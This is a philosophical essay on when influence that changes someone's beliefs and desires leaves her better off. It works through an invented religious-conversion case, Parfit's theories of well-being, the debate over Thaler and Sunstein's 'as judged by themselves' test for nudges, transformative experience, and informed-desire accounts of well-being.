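# Evaluating influence on beliefs and desires when the standard of benefit is contested

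## What it takes to say that someone was influenced for the better

Parents, teachers, advertisers, governments and, lately, chatbots all change what people believe, want and do. Philosophers and economists who study such influence ask when it leaves a person better off. The question is easy to answer when her aims stay the same and someone helps her reach them. It is harder when the influence changes her aims, because she would ordinarily use them to judge whether her life had improved. A standard of benefit is the measure by which a change leaves someone better or worse off, and in these harder cases, using different standards can lead to opposite conclusions about the same person.

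Influence, in the broad, neutral sense, is anything one party does that changes another's beliefs, desires or choices. Rational persuasion influences people by offering reasons they can examine and reject. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, gives the example of a charity worker who asks a woman for a donation and points out her moral reasons to help people in need. A robber who demands her money or her life is also trying to get her money, but by coercion. Manipulation usually means influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people commonly find objectionable, though its definition is disputed. A nudge, as the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the word, is a change in how options are presented that predictably alters choices without removing any option or greatly changing its cost. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, imagines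 a library cafeteria whose menu lists the healthier dishes first. This is a nudge because diners tend to favour the dishes they see first and can still order any of the others.

### Ana's case

In an invented case, Ana has a career she values, but a member of a religious community persuades her to give it up and join. She rates the two lives from 0 to 10 before the conversations begin, and again some years after joining.

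| | Career | Community |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's earlier self | 8 | 3 |
| Ana's later self | 5 | 9 |

Ana's earlier self has the values she held before the influence, and her later self has the values she holds after it. She has lost five points by her earlier self's ratings, going from 8 to 3, but gained four by her later self's, going from 5 to 9. These figures assume that a point means the same to both selves. This is a large assumption, since a real Ana might well have stretched or shrunk her scale as her values changed. The case includes it to rule out the explanation that the two selves disagree only because they use the numbers differently.

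Cases like this arise in ordinary life. Pettigrew's main example is a person who prefers to remain child-free but knows that adopting a child would probably reverse that preference. He also cites evidence that emigrants come to share the values of their new country, at least to some extent. Economists call a preference endogenous when the influence or choice being evaluated has produced or altered it. Fabian and Dold (2022) note in *Agentic preferences* that several critics see such preferences as a serious obstacle to nudging.

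### Change, benefit and method

To say that someone influenced Ana for the better is to say that their influence changed her, that the change benefited her, and that their method was legitimate.

To tell whether the influence changed Ana, we need to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. She might already have been drifting out of her career. It also matters what changed, and when. Perhaps the conversations changed only her choice, and the years of communal life then changed her ratings. The cafeteria menu changes a diner's lunch but not her wish for a long life, so we can judge the nudge by a goal she already had. Pettigrew uses the term "means paternalism" for the view that governments may help people toward their existing goals. Ends paternalism goes further and allows a government to steer people by goals that it thinks are better than theirs. Ana's goals themselves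 changed, so anyone who appeals to "her goals" has to specify whether they mean the earlier or the later ones.

Whether an influence benefits someone is independent of the method used. Suppose everyone accepted one measure of benefit. The member might have described the community accurately, answered Ana's questions and urged her to try it for a month, and the life might then have suited her. The same honest conversation might also have led her into a life that suited her badly, because good reasons can support the wrong choice when the evidence is thin. Or the member might have lied to Ana that her employer was about to dismiss her, and she might have flourished in the community or been miserable there. Either method could also have left her neither better nor worse off, or there might be no available answer about whether she benefited.

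Whether influence benefits someone is a separate question from whether it is permissible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), few if any philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms its target. In one of the entry's examples, a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend probably did right on balance, but it would have been better if he had found another way. Someone can also be sure that a neighbour's way of life is bad for him and still think that nobody may interfere with it.

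One complication is that the philosopher Anne Barnhill, whose definition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, defines manipulation partly in terms of the target's self-interest. Her manipulator leaves someone with beliefs, wants or feelings that are faulty by the standards proper to them, and does so in ways "typically not in her self-interest". On that definition, identifying manipulation requires some view of what is good for people, though "typically" allows for exceptional cases in which the target gains. The other complication is that a bad method may itself make a life worse. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) includes being manipulated and being deceived among the things that one kind of theory counts as bad for people, whatever they want. If that theory is right, the lie was bad for Ana in one way even in the story where she flourished, though the other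 goods in her new life could still outweigh that harm.

### Three theories of well-being

So far the argument has relied on a measure of benefit without supplying one, and some such measure is unavoidable. Writing about nudges in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, Hausman (2022) points out that regarding a choice as flawed and in need of correction requires some standard of correctness. Theories of well-being try to say what is ultimately good for a person, as distinct from what is admirable in her or useful to others. Parfit's division of these theories into three kinds has become standard.

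Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The utilitarian Jeremy Bentham measured both by their duration and intensity. A hedonist would treat Ana's ratings as rough evidence at most and ask how her days feel. If the community gives her more contentment and less misery than her career would have, joining was good for her, even if the doctrine that consoles her is false. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person whatever experiences she most valued for the rest of her life, without her knowing that they were unreal. Nozick thought it a mistake to plug in, because people want to do things and not just to have the experience of doing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* warns against dismissing hedonism so quickly, since a hedonist can reply that people get more pleasure from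 activities when they believe them valuable in their own right. Parfit argues that quenching a thirst and reading a tragedy share no distinctive feeling, and that both are pleasures because people want them while they are having them. On the resulting view, preference-hedonism, the better of two experiences is the one the person prefers. If the community changed which experiences Ana prefers, it would then also have changed the standard a hedonist uses to judge whether she benefited.

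Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Parfit imagines a drug that is neither pleasant nor painful to take but that creates an extremely strong craving every morning, together with a lifelong free supply. If we simply add up satisfied desires, making someone an addict benefits her, because each satisfied craving raises the total. The community would likewise benefit Ana by instilling any daily longing in her and then satisfying it. Parfit finds it more plausible to count only global desires, which concern a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. On this view the addiction is no benefit, because the person prefers, both before and after, not to be an addict. Ana's case remains unresolved, because her global preference itself reversed. Her lack of regret does not settle the matter either. Parfit compares going to a party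 with staying at home to read *King Lear*, and supposes that he would regret neither. If lack of regret proved a choice better, each evening would have been better than the other. Similarly, Ana is glad that she joined, but had she stayed and kept her old ratings, she would have been glad of that. Parfit proposes asking how strong the person's preference would be in each alternative, which requires some way of comparing one self's scores with the other's.

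Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of good things include moral goodness, rational activity, the development of one's abilities, knowledge and the awareness of true beauty. On such a theory, Ana's earlier and later judgments are both evidence about which life is better for her, and either could be wrong. Her career may have developed her abilities more, while the community may offer deeper friendship and a morally better life, so the answer depends on what the list contains and how much weight each item has. Critics call these theories elitist because they imply that something can be good for a person who neither enjoys nor wants it. One response is a hybrid theory, on which the goods count only if the person also enjoys or desires them. Such a theory would count the community's friendships as good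 for the later Ana, who cares for them, but might not if she lived there without caring for them. A list can also include autonomy, understood as living one's own life in an informed and reflective way, in which case how Ana came to join also matters to her well-being.

### Beliefs, desires and mistakes

The theories differ on whether a person can want the wrong things. Beliefs are easier to assess. If the member told Ana that people who leave the community get their savings back, someone can check the rules. Many desires can be checked in the same way because they rest on beliefs. If Ana wants to join because she believes what she heard about the savings, learning that it was false removes her reason for wanting to. But she may also want a life of prayer for its own sake. That desire is basic, meaning that it does not rest on a belief about what the life will bring her. It is disputed whether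 a basic desire can be mistaken.

Parfit (2001) thinks that desires can be mistaken, because facts can count in favour of having a desire just as they can count in favour of having a belief. Ana could therefore be wrong about whether she has good reason to want a life of prayer. A desire theorist appeals only to what a person would prefer if she knew the facts that involve no judgement of value, so on this view her basic desires cannot be mistaken once she knows those facts. The usual test case is John Rawls's example of a man who could do important mathematics and who prefers, knowing this, to count blades of grass. If that life is bad for him, a desire can be defective even when every belief behind it is true. Some accept instead that counting grass is best for him, provided that he is informed and not neurotic. Parfit thinks it is an inadequate defence to say that no such people exist,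 since anyone who relies on it has already conceded that the theory gives the wrong answer about the imagined person.

Even when it is easy to check whether a belief is true, its truth does not determine whether it benefits the person who holds it. Suppose that the member tells Ana, accurately, that a project she once led injured people whom she can no longer help. Knowing this may do nothing for her except make her lose sleep. A false belief that her parents approve of the move may comfort her for years. Whether the comfort makes her life better depends on the theory of what makes a life go well. Parfit describes an exile who will never learn that his children's lives have gone badly, partly through his own mistakes as a parent. According to preference-hedonism, this does not make the exile's life worse, because he never learns of it. According to what Parfit calls the Success Theory, which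 counts all of a person's desires about his own life, the exile's life is worse because he has failed at something he cared about greatly, even though he never finds out.

### What "contested" can mean

People who call the standard of benefit contested may have any of three things in mind, and different conclusions follow from each.

People who call the standard of benefit contested may mean only that people disagree about it. Ana's parents and her new friends probably do, and so do specialists. Pettigrew points out that theorists disagree about whether it is irrational to care less about one's future self, and that some nudges pass Thaler and Sunstein's test on one view and fail it on another. One party to such a disagreement may still be right.

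They may mean that the facts are hard to know. A standard example in the literature on well-being is an orphan who has trained as a monk from the earliest age. He is offered work outside as a cook or a gardener but stays because he has no conception of either life. One of those lives might well be better for him, but he is badly placed to tell. Similarly, Ana's earlier self knew the community only from outside, and her later self may remember the career poorly. If this is the problem, more evidence would help.

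Or they may mean that there is no fact to know. Perhaps no judgement of value states a fact. More narrowly, some lives may be better than others for Ana, but these two may be incommensurable, meaning that no common measure ranks them. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue that the chooser's own judgement gives no unique answer for life-changing choices, since people might be happy either way. This is a limit of one criterion, so there could still be a fact about what is good for Ana. Paul and Sunstein allow that other criteria of welfare might provide an answer, despite serious questions about incommensurability.

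### The rival standards

Whether the community changed Ana for the better depends on which of five competing standards is applied. The first is her earlier judgement, by which it did not, since she gave up a life she rated at 8 for one she rated at 3. The second is her later judgement, by which it did, although the influence being evaluated helped to produce that judgement. The third is her better-informed judgement, meaning what she would want for herself if she knew what both lives were like and reasoned well. The fourth is her unrecognised interests, which both her earlier and later selves may be wrong about, for instance because narrow options or her social position shaped what she wants. The fifth is the method of influence, by which a change that Ana reached by weighing reasons she was free to reject is better than one produced by deceit or pressure.

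## The person's own judgement, before and after

There are two good reasons to let Ana judge her own life. One is that she knows it best. She remembers what her working days were like and what she hoped would come of them, while an outsider has to infer this from what she tells him or rely on what suits most people. The other is respect. Anyone who overrules her has to replace her values with others, and will struggle to explain why she should live by them when the standard of benefit is contested. Paul and Sunstein mention both reasons and connect the chooser's authority with the liberal political tradition.

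These reasons support different kinds of deference. If Ana should judge because she knows most, then her judgement is evidence, and we should defer to anyone who knows more, as a doctor may about a drug. If she should judge because the life is hers, the doctor can inform her but has no right to decide. The reasons also favour different selves. Respect seems to favour her earlier self, because only that self is there to consult when the member of the community first approaches her. But only her later self knows what it is like to live in the community, so if knowledge is the reason to defer, it favours the later self.

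Even defenders of deference to people's choices accept that it has limits. Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, recommends that regulators adopt a working presumption in favour of respecting people's choices. Sunstein (2019), in *Back to Mill?*, considers people whose choices lead to early death or serious illness and bring them far too little in return. A lack of information or a bias may explain such choices, and correcting for either is compatible with the presumption. But he allows that the real difficulty may be the philosophical question of what a good life is.

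### The "as judged by themselves" test

Thaler and Sunstein test nudges by the chooser's own judgement. Their stated aim in *Nudge* (2008) is to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein compares a good nudge to satellite navigation, which finds a route to the destination the driver has picked, and he counts both as means paternalism.

The role of the chooser's judgement in the test is less clear. Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, first writes that people's own judgements are the lodestar, then specifies that the lodestar is welfare and that people's judgements are a good but imperfect test of it. If the chooser's judgement is the criterion, a nudge that she goes on disliking has failed, but if it is only evidence, the nudge might still have helped her. Hausman thinks the second statement retracts the first. The economist Robert Sugden proposes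 keeping both by making it a rule that planners must follow the chooser's judgement, because she is usually the best judge of her welfare. That seems the better reading, because a rule can be worth keeping even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer, particularly when the people who would make the exceptions are the ones doing the nudging.

The test must also specify when the person's judgement is taken. In the version that Pettigrew quotes from a manuscript by Paul and Sunstein, the test is whether people consider themselves better off after the nudge. In many cases the timing makes no difference, and Sunstein sorts the cases partly by whether it does.

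### Sunstein's three kinds of case

In the simplest cases, people already know what they want. Luke has heart disease and means to take his medication but forgets, so his doctor texts him reminders. Edna, a professor, thinks joining her university's retirement plan is a terrific idea but never gets round to it. The university then enrols everyone who does not opt out, and she stays in. Luke and Edna are glad afterwards, and both would have agreed beforehand. Sugden accepts that the test works in these cases.

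In other cases people know what they want but cannot make themselves do it. Ted smokes, wishes he had never started and has failed to quit. His government requires graphic pictures of diseased smokers on cigarette packets, and he stops because he cannot bear to look at them. Thaler and Sunstein describe such a person as part planner, with long-term aims, and part doer, who gives in to temptation. The pictures strengthen the planner. Ted wanted to quit before he saw them, so when he is grateful afterwards, he is confirming an aim that the pictures did not create.

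Sugden agrees that Ted's kind of case passes the test but doubts that it is common, since people have many other reasons for ignoring expert advice. Sunstein surveyed about 200 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and 70 per cent agreed that they had a self-control issue. Sugden replies that the question covered every domain of life and any issue "large or small", and that it began by telling respondents that many people believe they have such an issue, which is itself a nudge. He would rather count how many people use devices to restrain themselves. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, gamblers locked about 3,000 accounts a week by pressing a "panic button" that shut them out for a fixed period. That is roughly one user in 900 each week, or nearly 6 per cent in a year if nobody used the button twice. The figure is hard to interpret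 without knowing how many of the firm's customers gamble more than they want to. We also can't tell from either the survey or the betting figure how many people would welcome a nudge toward a particular diet or savings rate.

In the remaining, more difficult cases, either the person would be content with any of several outcomes, or the nudge produces the preference that she later uses to assess it. In one of Sunstein's examples, an employee whose default is a cheap health plan with limited cover prefers that plan and has no interest in switching, but she would prefer an expensive plan with generous cover if that were her default.

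Sunstein's most serious example is Thomas, who is ill and cannot decide whether to have an operation that has benefits and risks. In one world, his doctor advises him to have it and emphasises how much he has to lose if he does not, and Thomas has the operation. In the other, the doctor advises against it and emphasises how much he has to lose if he does, and Thomas declines. Sunstein supposes that Thomas will be happy, and possibly grateful, either way.

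Thomas has no preference before the doctor speaks, so if we apply the test then, neither piece of advice helps him toward anything he wants. If we apply it afterwards, both pieces of advice pass, even though they recommend opposite things, because Thomas judges himself better off for having had the operation in the first world and for having avoided it in the second. Patients like Thomas might also live five years longer with the operation. He could then be much worse off in one world but equally content in both, so we couldn't tell from his contentment which world was worse for him.

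Sunstein concedes that the test does not give a unique answer for Thomas and that some direct inquiry into welfare is unavoidable. He adds that planners might look at what informed people choose when they have to choose actively. He still thinks the test is useful because it rules out some nudges. Another of his characters, Gretchen, likes the high-calorie meals in her employer's cafeteria. After the employer makes the salads more prominent, she chooses salad and likes that too. The nudge would have failed the test if she had disliked the salad.

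### Whether there is a true preference underneath

Sugden also has a more basic objection than the lack of a unique answer. A planner who says that Thomas or Gretchen chose wrongly by their own standards needs to know what they would have preferred without the error. As Sugden reads them, Thaler and Sunstein try to reconstruct "latent" preferences, the ones that fully informed choosers would reveal if their psychology did not mislead them. He and two co-authors have argued that this amounts to imagining an inner rational agent, with stable preferences of its own, inside an error-prone psychological shell. Psychology gives little reason to believe in such an agent. Someone who makes no mistakes may still take the nearest dish because she is busy and does not much mind what she eats, so removing errors would not make her choice any less dependent on the layout of the counter.

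Sugden concludes that the test has two readings and that Thaler and Sunstein switch between them. If the test refers to latent preferences, it covers many nudges, but the planner has replaced the chooser's view of good reasoning with his own. If it refers to failures of self-control that people acknowledge, it respects their judgement but covers far fewer nudges.

Sunstein answers that he and Thaler openly embrace a mild paternalism, and that they meant the test to constrain paternalists, not to refute the charge of paternalism. He also thinks it is often psychologically accurate to say that people, such as Luke and Edna, have prior preferences that ignorance or bias stops them from satisfying. In many standard cases, he adds, a nudge changes what uninformed or biased people choose but not what informed and unbiased people choose, which gives planners some evidence of what the first group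 would want if they were informed and unbiased. For Thomas and Gretchen, he relies on the judgement they actually make afterwards, which doesn't require assuming an inner agent.

In his rejoinder, Sugden argues that the later judgement is no more stable than the earlier one. On his account, a nudge changes the context rather than replacing an old preference with a new one, and Thomas's preferences depend on context throughout. Suppose Thomas agrees to the operation and then, shortly before surgery, reads a medical website that frames the choice the opposite way. He may wish he had refused. Because his judgement about what makes him better off varies with the frame, a planner cannot use it to decide which frame to put him in.

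This is a strong reply in Thomas's case, and it shows that Sunstein assumed too much in supposing that Thomas would stay happy. It is weaker against lasting changes of value. After some years in the community, Ana might rate it at 9 whichever website she had just read. Her judgement would then be stable, but the worry is that the influence helped to make it stable.

Hausman accepts Sugden's criticism of the inner agent and tries to defend nudging without relying on that idea. He describes a friend, a borderline diabetic, who takes a second helping of chocolate mousse one night and regrets it the next morning. Her change of preference doesn't show that she made a mistake, since people who want toast one day and cereal the next haven't made one. Hausman points out that policymakers are in no position to find out whether her true preference was to abstain, or whether she may really be a repressed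 epicure who has not shaken off an ascetic upbringing. They do know that fruit is healthier than mousse, that it is good to be healthier and that mousse has no generally important advantage over fruit. Such prudential rules of thumb are too rough to justify a ban, but Hausman thinks they are good enough to justify putting the fruit at the front, where anyone who wants the mousse can still reach past it.

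Hausman openly gives up the chooser's judgement as the criterion, and he admits that the rules of thumb avoid the hard questions about what well-being consists in. This matters little for desserts and pensions, because few people dispute the rules. There is no comparable rule about whether a career is better than a religious life, so Hausman's proposal works best where the standard of benefit is least contested.

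### Transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience explains why choices like Ana's are harder than choices about lunch. Friedman's *Epistemically Transformative Experience* (2015) quotes Paul's definitions. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could learn only from an experience of that kind. It is personally transformative if it substantially changes her core preferences or how she experiences being herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love for the first time as an example of both. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) counts religious conversions, such as those of the Apostle Paul and Saint Augustine, as transformative experiences, and Ana's move into the community plausibly belongs with them.

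Someone who has not experienced a change can ask people who have, but their answers may reflect preferences that the change gave them. Paul (2014), in *Transformative Experience*, imagines a person with a single chance to become a vampire, one who would drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All her friends and relatives have become vampires and recommend it enthusiastically. Their reports are presumably sincere, but they reflect vampires' preferences, and she does not yet know whether to want such preferences.

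Both reasons for deferring to the chooser therefore weaken at the same point. Ana has no special knowledge beforehand of what life in the community would be like for her, and once she has that knowledge, she judges the life by values she acquired there. Paul and Sunstein find the test indeterminate for such experiences. This difficulty differs from the one Sugden describes in Thomas's case. The website could change Thomas's mind again within the hour, whereas a convert's two possible later selves may disagree for life, each with settled views and able to explain them.

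We could make the test stricter by requiring the person's approval both before and after the change. Ana's move would then fail, and so would a nudge toward adoption in Pettigrew's child-free case. But in another of Pettigrew's examples, a man's change passes the stricter test and still seems bad for him. The figures in that example are Pettigrew's.

| Value the man puts on each life | Child-free | Parent |
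|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |
| After not adopting | 120 | 128 |

The man prefers parenthood before he adopts, by 128 to 120, and still prefers it afterwards, by 12 to 8, so he would approve at both times. Yet he ends up in a life that he values at 12, when he could have had one that he valued at 120 and regretted only slightly. Approval compares the two lives on the scale the person has at the time, so it doesn't reflect how far the value he places on both has fallen. The example assumes that the numbers mean the same before and after, as Ana's do. Pettigrew's solution gives weight to the values of past and future selves together, which means giving up the idea that one self at one time can be the judge.

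### The self-confirmation objection

Approval produced by the influence itself is suspect for another reason, which applies even if the person's later life is happy. In Ana's case, the argument is as follows.

1. The influence helped to give Ana the values by which she now approves of it.
2. If she had stayed in her career, she would have kept values by which she approved of staying.
3. If she would have approved of whichever life she ended up in, her approval is no evidence that one life is better for her than the other.
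4. So Ana's later approval does not by itself show that the influence benefited her.

Even if the conclusion is right, the community may have been good for Ana, and something other than her approval may be able to show it. The third premise also allows for degrees. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 in 100 people would approve of a change that was good for them and 60 in 100 would approve of one that was bad. If someone first thought the two equally likely and then heard a person approve, they should raise the probability of benefit from 50 to 60 per cent. If everyone approved in both cases, the probability would stay at 50 per cent.

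Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, examines the same pattern in what she calls "you'll be glad I did it" reasoning, which parents use to justify decisions they make for their children. She asks whether the parents act permissibly, but much of her argument also applies to benefit. In her most striking example, which is supposedly true, an old clown of the Fratellini family blessed his father on French television for having broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The father could perhaps have predicted this gratitude, but few people would think it justified what he did.

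Fabian and Dold discuss a milder example from cafeteria research, a proposal to give customers smaller plates. Its proponents noted that customers were as satisfied as before. But the customers may have had no bias for the smaller plates to correct. If plate size sets the norm for how much to eat, a new norm could leave people equally satisfied without helping them do anything they had wanted to do. Fabian and Dold conclude that relying on people's approval after the fact can permit plain manipulation.

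Howard argues that a person's approval of an influence can count even if the influence caused it. It depends on whether the influence simply implanted the approval or whether the person came over time to hold values for which she can now offer reasons of her own. John Rawls came close to saying that approval caused by the influence never counts. In his example, a psychiatrist's shock treatment makes a patient abandon one philosophical belief for another, and Rawls thought it irrelevant that the patient might later endorse both the new belief and the treatment. Howard accepts that if the psychiatrist says the patient will be glad of the treatment, and can explain her gladness only by the fact that he administered it, he has given a cause and no justification. But she thinks Rawls moves too quickly, because every value a person holds has some causal history.

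### Why education seems different

Education is the hardest case for anyone who dismisses all approval of an influence that the influence itself caused. A boy dreads his piano lessons, but his parents make him go, and at thirty he is glad they did. He appreciates the lessons because they trained his ear, yet most people would still count his gladness in the lessons' favour.

The pupil's gratitude for his piano lessons counts as evidence partly because he can point to things other people can check, such as that he reads music and plays with friends. It also counts because his approval was never guaranteed. Plenty of pupils give up the piano and call it a waste of time, and nothing in the lessons prevents them from concluding this. A school that trained its pupils to treat every outside criticism as a trick would produce far more uniform gratitude, but that gratitude would be much weaker evidence.

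Howard proposes considering the attitudes the person would have in all the relevant possible futures, including those in which nobody influenced him. Without lessons, the boy might well have grown into a man who wished that somebody had made him learn. If so, both of his possible later selves favour the lessons. Had the clown grown up with sound legs, he would presumably not wish that his father had broken them. Howard also discusses a deaf baby whose parents must decide whether he should have cochlear implants to help him perceive speech. He may grow up glad to belong to the Deaf community if they decline, and glad of the implants if they accept. Predicting that he will be glad of one choice therefore doesn't show that it is the better one, and the same is true for Ana.

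Comparing possible futures improves on asking only the self who results from the influence, and it answers the third premise directly where the possible selves agree. But it does not entirely remove the influence of the person's surroundings. The untaught man, for example, may regret his ignorance of music only because he lives among people who admire pianists.

### How far the earlier self's authority extends

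One reason to rely on a person's earlier judgement is that the influence had not yet shaped her values. But cases of ignorance, addiction and childhood show that this is not enough to make that judgement decisive.

Hausman gives the example of Gertrude in *Hamlet*, who drinks wine without knowing that someone has poisoned it. She wanted wine and did not want poison, so someone who knocked the cup from her hand would override her choice but serve her preferences. She was wrong about the cup by her own standard. Much of what people call respecting the earlier self is respect for that person's aims, which leaves a lot of room to correct their beliefs. People dispute how far this correction can go before the preferences are no longer the person's own. Transformative experience also limits such correction, because a better description could not have cured Ana's ignorance of communal life.

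Addiction can give the earlier self conflicting desires. Ted wanted the next cigarette and also wanted to be rid of cigarettes, so deferring to what he wanted requires deciding which desire should take priority. This is fairly easy in Ted's case, since in his calmer moments he had wished he had never started, and he had tried to quit. It would be harder with a smoker who had no such wish. He might thank whoever made him stop, but the self-confirmation objection would apply to his thanks unless there was reason to think he would also have come to regret smoking if he had carried on.

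A child's earlier self may not have the values that would give her judgement authority. A baby has no view about implants, and a boy of seven who hates the piano has not formed his view of music by considering the alternatives. If his objection were decisive, hardly anyone could be educated against their inclination. As Howard reports, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin therefore describes parental paternalism as a wager that the child will one day recognise its wisdom. Howard's condition for winning the wager is demanding, because the child must endorse the decision itself and not just welcome the result. A child whose father quadruples her modest college fund on slot machines may be pleased with the money without endorsing his decision to gamble. The authority of a child's judgement presumably grows as her values become settled and her own, so it is a matter of degree for adolescents and sometimes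 for adults too.

### What each judgement can show

Only the earlier judgement is available in time to prevent anything. Ana, for example, could have refused to join. It is also the only judgement that the influence cannot have produced, because it came first. This makes it particularly good for identifying the kind of help Luke, Edna and Ted received, where someone can check that the aim existed before the help. It is a poor guide to goods that a person has to learn to appreciate.

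The later judgement draws on experience of the life itself, and it is more informative when it is unfavourable. Influence usually makes people more likely to approve of its result, so someone who regrets the result does so despite that influence. In the invented figures above, 10 in 100 people disapproved of a good change and 40 in 100 of a bad one. Disapproval should therefore lower the probability of benefit from 50 to 20 per cent, whereas approval raised it by only 10 points. If Ana had rated the life at 3 after some years in the community, among people who praised it daily, that would be good evidence that joining had been a mistake, while her rating of 9 is much weaker evidence that it was not.

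## What the person would want with better information

Neither of Ana's selves is well placed to judge. Her earlier self has never lived in the community, and her later self judges the career by values she acquired after leaving it. Several philosophers propose asking instead what a person would want, or want for herself, if she had full information and reasoned well. On their view, influence benefits her when it moves her towards these idealised preferences.

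Some simple cases support using what a person would want with better information as the standard of benefit. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be miserable. He also imagines having no desire for pineapple, which might benefit him, only because he has never tasted it. Better information would correct her desire and his lack of one.

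### Brandt's test and Railton's adviser

The philosopher Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed that "good" should mean what it is rational to desire. He counted a desire as rational if the person would have it after a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) describes a process in which the person draws only on the accepted science of his day, facts that public evidence supports, and logic. He repeatedly and vividly pictures all of this information that could affect particular desires, and nobody urges any values on him. Suppose a man craves promotion because his parents praised him only when he beat other children. He may believe nothing false about promotion, yet the craving might fade after he dwelt repeatedly on where it came from and how little he enjoyed his last promotion.

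A stubborn enough desire passes this test. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* quotes Brandt as counting a desire irrational only to the extent that repeated exposure to the facts would diminish it. If the community had instilled a longing in Ana so deeply that no fact could weaken it, the longing would be rational by Brandt's standard, though it might not be if the community had instilled it less deeply.

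According to Peter Railton, a person's good is what they would want themselves to want, or to pursue, if they considered their present situation with full and vivid information about themselves and their circumstances, and without errors of reasoning ("Facts and Values", 1986, quoted in Shemmer, *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, 2011). Shemmer shortens this to the formula that something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it.

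Railton's account uses an informed adviser because information changes people. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving theorems. The informed self would like to tackle a hard problem, but that has little bearing on what would make the labourer's life good. The adviser can know the joys of mathematics and still recommend something else to a man who has never studied it.

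### Why tie the standard to the person at all

According to Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, the main attraction of such views is that they make a person's good depend on something in herself. If her good had no connection with what moves her, it would be hard to see why she should care about it. An objective list theorist may have to tell Ana that a life is good for her even if nothing about it could ever appeal to her. An idealiser never has to say this, but can still tell her that she is currently mistaken about what is good for her.

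In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch doubts that idealisers can have both advantages. We put a fresh battery in a watch because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be correct and a fresh battery would be pointless. Likewise, if desires make things good for people, Enoch sees no reason to improve the desires first, unless there is already a truth about value for them to track.

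Sobel replies that the improvement is meant to get the facts about the options right, and these are not facts about value. Someone comparing ice creams cleanses his palate between flavours to find out what each is like, and this doesn't assume that he ought to prefer any of them. If he would stop wanting something once he knew what it was like, then in a sense he wanted something else. This seems a good answer for ice cream, because tasting a flavour doesn't change the taster's preferences much. But in Ana's case, finding out what the life is like may change the person doing the comparing.

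### Ana's informed adviser

Suppose Ana's adviser knows that her career was about to turn into administrative work she would have hated, and that she would have made close friends in the community. The adviser might then want her to join, in which case the member's influence would have benefited her even if he lied to her about her savings. If the facts were different, the adviser might want her to stay, and Ana's later rating of 9 would not count against that advice. The adviser might also recommend a third life that neither self had considered.

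Because Railton's adviser considers a person's "present situation," the advice can depend on when the adviser is consulted. After Ana has spent ten years in the community, the adviser may well tell her to stay, since by then her friends are there and her old profession has changed. That would not show that joining was a good idea. To evaluate the influence, we have to ask what the adviser, comparing both complete lives, would have wanted for Ana before the member first spoke to her.

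The adviser also needs some basis for her advice. Shemmer points out that a man may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often just because it suits him. An adviser's wishes for Ana could be self-interested in the same way, unless we require her to be benevolent. But being benevolent means trying to promote someone's well-being, which is what the appeal to an adviser was supposed to explain.

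One of Shemmer's examples is close to Ana's case. A man's informed self undergoes a religious conversion that his information permits but does not require, and then wants the man to convert too. Shemmer thinks it would be unreasonable for the man to convert, even if he knew his informed self wanted him to. He therefore requires that the adviser's recommendation be justifiable, at least in principle, to the person or to someone she has good reason to trust. Under this condition, an adviser could recommend the community to Ana because of the friendships she would make there, but not merely because the adviser had come to share its values. Shemmer concedes that the resulting account falls short of what people ordinarily mean by well-being. It would presumably exclude some goods that nobody can justify to a person until they have changed her.

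### Whether one mind could compare every life

Ana's adviser has to know what each life would be like from the inside. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this requirement makes the approach unworkable. If the adviser lives the lives one after another, she arrives in the community having already lived many other lives, and her first morning there cannot strike her as it would strike Ana. Sobel's example is a first kiss, which nobody can experience as a first kiss after many others. She could instead forget each life before beginning the next and recover all the memories at the end. But she might then remember preferring the career while she lived that life and the community while she lived there, and she would need some way to combine the two preferences.

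Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, gives a different reason to doubt that such an adviser could exist. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, illustrates this reason with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. To fully appreciate either life, a person must already be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

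Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He adds that her arguments concern "full" information in the strictest sense, so they may not affect a view based on what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. Murphy (1999) likewise suggests that a more modest condition might avoid both Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism*, gwern's LessWrong outline of Sobel's argument, replies that an account of well-being need not rank every pair of lives. If some of a person's informed selves would recommend one life and some the other, perhaps the two are incomparable.

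These replies make the standard usable for many choices, but perhaps not for Ana's. Her two lives differ in the values she would hold, and the comparison is least secure when values differ. If we conclude that the two lives are incomparable, we cannot use the standard to determine whether the member benefited her.

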